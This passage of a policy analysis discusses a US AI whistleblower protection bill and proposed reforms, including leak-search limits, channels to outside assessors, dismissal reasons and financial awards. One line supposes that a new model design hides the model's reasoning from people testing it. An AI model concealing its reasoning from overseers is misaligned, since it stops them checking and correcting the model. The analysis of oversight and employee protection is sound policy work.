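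### Weaknesses in the bill

Suppose the engineer discovers that a model can help someone grow a pathogen, and tells her manager the same morning. The company hasn't yet failed to respond, so its lawyers could argue that she hasn't reported an AI violation. She would have a better claim after watching the company do nothing for a month. The bill is therefore least clear about early internal warnings, the kind companies say they want.

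Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but want Congress to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that these words would require an employee to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and would let a company point to any response, however cosmetic. The words do protect a company from lawsuits over dangers it is already handling, but such a company has no need to punish the person who pointed out the danger.

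The bill also does not cover breaches of state law. An engineer who reports that OpenAI skipped a test its framework requires may be reporting a breach of SB 53, but for the federal bill to protect her, she would also have to show a danger. Gitau and colleagues would add state AI laws. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, would also cover breaches of a company's own safety protocols. That would help staff at companies that make detailed promises, but it might encourage companies to make vaguer ones.

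The bill also doesn't say whether "back pay" includes equity, which is a large part of what AI companies pay their staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put Anthropic engineers' median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court left equity out, "double" back pay for a year out of work would be 86% to 112% of a year's normal pay. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) proposes one sentence that would expressly make taking back equity a form of retaliation.

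They also want Congress to copy SEC Rule 21F-17, which would make it illegal to impose a silencing agreement at all. The bill makes such agreements unenforceable against someone who has reported, but an employee who doesn't know that may never report. Companies would have to rewrite their contracts, which is a small expense.

Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise. This might matter in a case Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Under the presumption, the company would have to produce its evidence first. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a report to gain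 90 days of protection, but her employer could defeat the presumption with appraisals written before she reported.

Employees on work visas can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work for up to two years at a time while a retaliation complaint is pending. To guard against weak claims filed only to extend a visa, the proposal would require documentary evidence of the report and of what the employer did next.

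### The bill's prospects and its rivals

The bill has many supporters and no well-known opponent, but it has made little progress. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode AI, endorsed it in a letter to the Senate committee handling it, according to Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, the lead Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House version has been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session where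 members amend a bill and vote on it.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The change may not hurt the bill, since it has sponsors in both parties, but the bill will compete for attention with much larger AI bills.

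Those bills pay little attention to employees. In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have established whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it in July, appears to have dropped them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and mentions no employee protections in any of the three.

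The SAFE AI Act could still help employees indirectly, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. California law already protects some reports to government, so an engineer who told a federal evaluator about a skipped test might have protection that she would lack if she told an independent organisation such as METR. The other two bills rely on independent organisations, so Congress would need to add protection for people who talk to them.

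### Limits on searching for the person who reported

A company in California can probably search every direct message to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint without breaking the law, as long as it doesn't then punish the author. Lawmakers could ban the search itself. The rule might forbid employers from using messages, access logs or AI tools to identify someone who made a safety report, except when there is specific evidence of a serious crime such as theft of a model's weights.

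In a precedent from banking, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. He never identified the author. In the United States, Gitau and colleagues propose a clause against impeding or discouraging protected reports. The clause might cover such a search, though they wrote it mainly with confidentiality agreements in mind.

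Under a ban, a company couldn't identify some people who file malicious reports, but it could still question them through a hotline's anonymous inbox. It is harder to protect a complainant when a newspaper prints the same details a week after she complains internally, because a search for the leaker may identify her too. Lawmakers can't prevent this without banning leak investigations, but they could require investigators to start from the article rather than the complaint, and not to tell her managers what they learn about her.

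That works only if the people looking for leaks don't also receive the complaints. At OpenAI, security investigators can receive misconduct reports. The company could instead send all reports to a separate team, which could pass on facts without names. Security staff need to know that someone may have copied the weights, but they seldom need to know who noticed. The separate team could also promise not to punish an employee for minor breaches, such as using Signal with a colleague, that come out when she explains how she knows. A company would worry that leakers could escape punishment by confessing, so the promise should exclude disclosures to competitors or the press.

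Separation costs a larger company a few salaries, and a smaller one could hire an outside firm.

#### Who approves a search?

A company could also require someone outside the security team, such as a lawyer who answers to the independent directors, to approve each search. Investigators would state in each request what prompted the search, whose messages it covered and for which dates, and a log would record what they opened. In the hypothetical leak that began with 3,000 employees, the approver might allow a search of messages belonging to the 60 people who had opened the document and refuse a search of everyone else's. If a company made 50 requests a year and each took two hours to review, one lawyer would spend about two and a half weeks a year on them. Urgent searches could go ahead without prior approval and be reviewed the next day.

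A lawyer on the company's payroll may approve every search, but an employee who sues could still obtain the log and see whether the search began before or after she complained. The log would also help an honest company show that it was investigating a real leak before she complained.

### A right to discuss safety on company systems

Under the labour board's current rule, employers can generally keep non-business discussion off their email systems. A future board could restore employees' right to use work email for protected discussion, but that would not help much with a warning about risks only to the public. Congress could create a separate right to discuss AI safety on work systems, or a company could promise one.

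A company could set up a standing channel for everyone with permission to know about a given model. Managers would not be allowed to delete posts or remove people for criticism, and a named executive would have to reply within a few days.

Staff already write their doubts on Slack, and a company is better off if the record also contains an answer, even though its lawyers would dislike having every doubt in writing, where a state attorney general might later quote it. A right to post would do little for employees the company could fire for using it, so the law or policy should also treat posts in the channel as reports to management.

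### Written reasons for dismissal

The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. A law could entitle any dismissed employee to such an explanation on request. Minnesota already requires employers to give a truthful written reason to dismissed employees who ask in time, and it remains an at-will state. For safety staff, the statement should name the rule, the conduct and the date, and the company should preserve the person's messages long enough for them to bring a claim.

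Requiring employers to give an employee a written explanation when they discipline her would be among the cheapest reforms. Employers would object that the explanation might reveal secrets, or that their lawyers would make it uselessly vague. But the employee usually knows the secret already, and the company could give her the explanation in confidence. Even a vague explanation would help, because a company that wrote "misuse of email" would find it awkward to tell a jury later that it disciplined her for using Signal.

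### Channels the employer does not run

An outside adviser can help before an employee makes a report. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask questions of independent experts they help choose. An engineer could ask, without naming her company or model, whether the comparison group in a biological-weapons test makes sense. The expert can't check the facts, and the law may not protect her if she reveals too much. But she may learn that her worry is mistaken, or become sure enough to raise it.

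A permanent ombudsman could do more if companies agreed to let it see documents. NASA plays a similar role in aviation. It neither employs nor regulates airline pilots, and it has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, removing identifying details before sharing them. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, where only a few people may know how a test worked, so an ombudsman might have to hold some reports until it could combine them with others.

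Direct access to the board would help when senior managers are the problem. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would give each company an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and would give a union representative a seat on the board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill, and it would also require companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's permission to operate, so it is unlikely to pass soon. A board could appoint a safety officer without any law. Directors may lack the expertise to judge a warning and may rely on the executives it criticises, but they could hire evaluators if they had their own budget.

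Government channels are short of expertise. A state attorney general's lawyers can recognise a false statement to customers more easily than a flawed evaluation. A federal office with technical staff could use a secure inbox to question an employee who reported a concern, then ask the company for raw test results. That request could expose her if it came a few days after her report. If the office asked every developer for the same results each quarter, a request prompted by a tip would look like all the others.

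Companies might fear that the office would leak their secrets or that politicians would misuse it. Congress could limit what information the office keeps and make it a crime to disclose the name of anyone who reports a concern. It would also have to pay enough to hire people whom AI companies want.

### Rules for talking to outside assessors

Assessors who work inside a company are well placed to hear concerns because staff can talk to them about a test while it is running. Anthropic has given METR's staff employee-like access, though its own employees may not share model architectures with them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who support AI whistleblowers, reports that Sam Altman called such access "a great idea" in September. However, the agreements OpenAI signed in November are narrower.

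More companies will soon have to decide what employees may tell outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire such auditors. The deadline follows an accord that President Trump called "morally binding", which suggests that no court will enforce the accord.

A company could set out on one page what staff may tell assessors. It might let them discuss test results, methods and incidents with named assessors on an approved channel that managers don't read, but not share weights or customer data. On the same page, the company would name someone who can settle doubtful cases the same day and promise not to fire anyone for a good-faith mistake. If OpenAI had given Korbak such a page in July, he and the company would have much less to dispute.

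Anthropic's exclusion of architectures protects a valuable secret, but it could stop staff from warning that a new design hides a model's reasoning. Company rules could let staff describe this effect without revealing the design, for example by reporting how often people could no longer follow the model's reasoning in a test. The rules could also let an assessor that is not allowed to publish an unverified warning, such as Apollo at OpenAI, share it confidentially with the board's safety committee.

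Every additional person with access adds some risk of a leak, but companies accept the same risk whenever they hire, and they can require assessors to follow the same security rules as staff. Assessors also have reason to stay on good terms with the company because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, a developer can withdraw a tester's access after an inconvenient finding. A fixed-term contract would reduce that pressure. Gitau and colleagues would extend whistleblower protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

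### Published statistics

If companies published what happens to employees who report safety concerns, staff could judge the risk of reporting. The most useful figures would be how many reports the company received, how long it took to resolve them, how often it changed something as a result, and how many of the people who reported left within a year. Suppose 40 people reported over several years and eight of them left within a year of reporting. If the company normally loses 10% of its staff annually, about four would be expected to leave, and eight or more would leave by chance about one time in 25. Eight departures wouldn't prove retaliation, but they would justify asking why those people left.

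Publishing these figures takes little effort, though a company with three reports a year would have to combine several years to avoid identifying anyone. Executives might try to lower the number of reports because a small number looks good. An anonymous survey of how many employees saw a problem and didn't report it would make that harder. The company could add random "yes" answers to the survey, as researchers did with garment workers in Bangladesh, so that no answer incriminates anyone.

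### Financial awards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases that result from their information. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold, an average of about $5 million, though a few very large awards raise that figure. Grassley's bill offers no awards. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress typically creates awards only when it passes overarching standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI.

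Large awards require large fines. The highest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so an award of 30% would be $300,000, far less than the roughly $2 million of equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. If Congress set the same maximum for safety violations, a company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined $50 million, and an award of 10% to 30% would be $5 million to $15 million.

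Critics worry that awards encourage weak tips, or tempt employees to let a violation grow before reporting it. The SEC reduces both problems by paying only when a case succeeds, and it can make awards smaller for unreasonable delay. But awards would not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine to share. Grants for legal fees and lost income would help that person more, and AIWI already offers some.

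### Secrets, false reports and the meaning of "danger"

Grassley's bill handles trade secrets mainly by limiting who may receive a report. An employee is protected if she tells her manager or the government about a dangerous design, but not if she tells a competitor. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", so a company could argue that it excludes someone who broke into restricted files to find evidence. Letting her report to any member of Congress is riskier, since congressional offices vary in how well they protect technical secrets. Creating a secure office to receive such reports would be safer than narrowing the right to make them.

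Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosures to the public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if there is an imminent and serious danger, much as the EU Directive does. This is the hardest proposal to accept on security grounds, because nobody can take back a secret once a newspaper has published it. Congress could protect employees who disclose that a danger exists, but exclude technical details that would help someone cause harm. An employee could then say publicly that a model had failed a biological-weapons test without explaining how to reproduce the result.

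False reports are a smaller problem than they seem. The bill protects an employee only if she reasonably believes what she reports, so someone who invents a danger has no protection. An employer could still dismiss an employee for unrelated misconduct. Investigating mistaken reports takes time, but engineers already routinely investigate false alarms from their software.

Deciding what counts as a danger is harder when no law defines one. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that releases a model able to plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage, with safeguards that staff think anyone could evade. This falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but Grassley's phrase "substantial and specific danger" would probably cover it. The phrase comes from the law protecting federal employees, so courts have applied it for decades.

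The reasonable-belief standard hasn't been applied to frontier AI, and experts on the same team may disagree in good faith about whether a test result is alarming. An employee would have to prove only that her belief was reasonable given what she knew, not that it was correct. Bullock and Arnold accept that highly speculative fears would probably remain unprotected. Companies could clarify what counts as reasonable by putting measurable danger thresholds in their safety frameworks. An engineer who reported that a model had crossed one could then easily show that her concern was reasonable.
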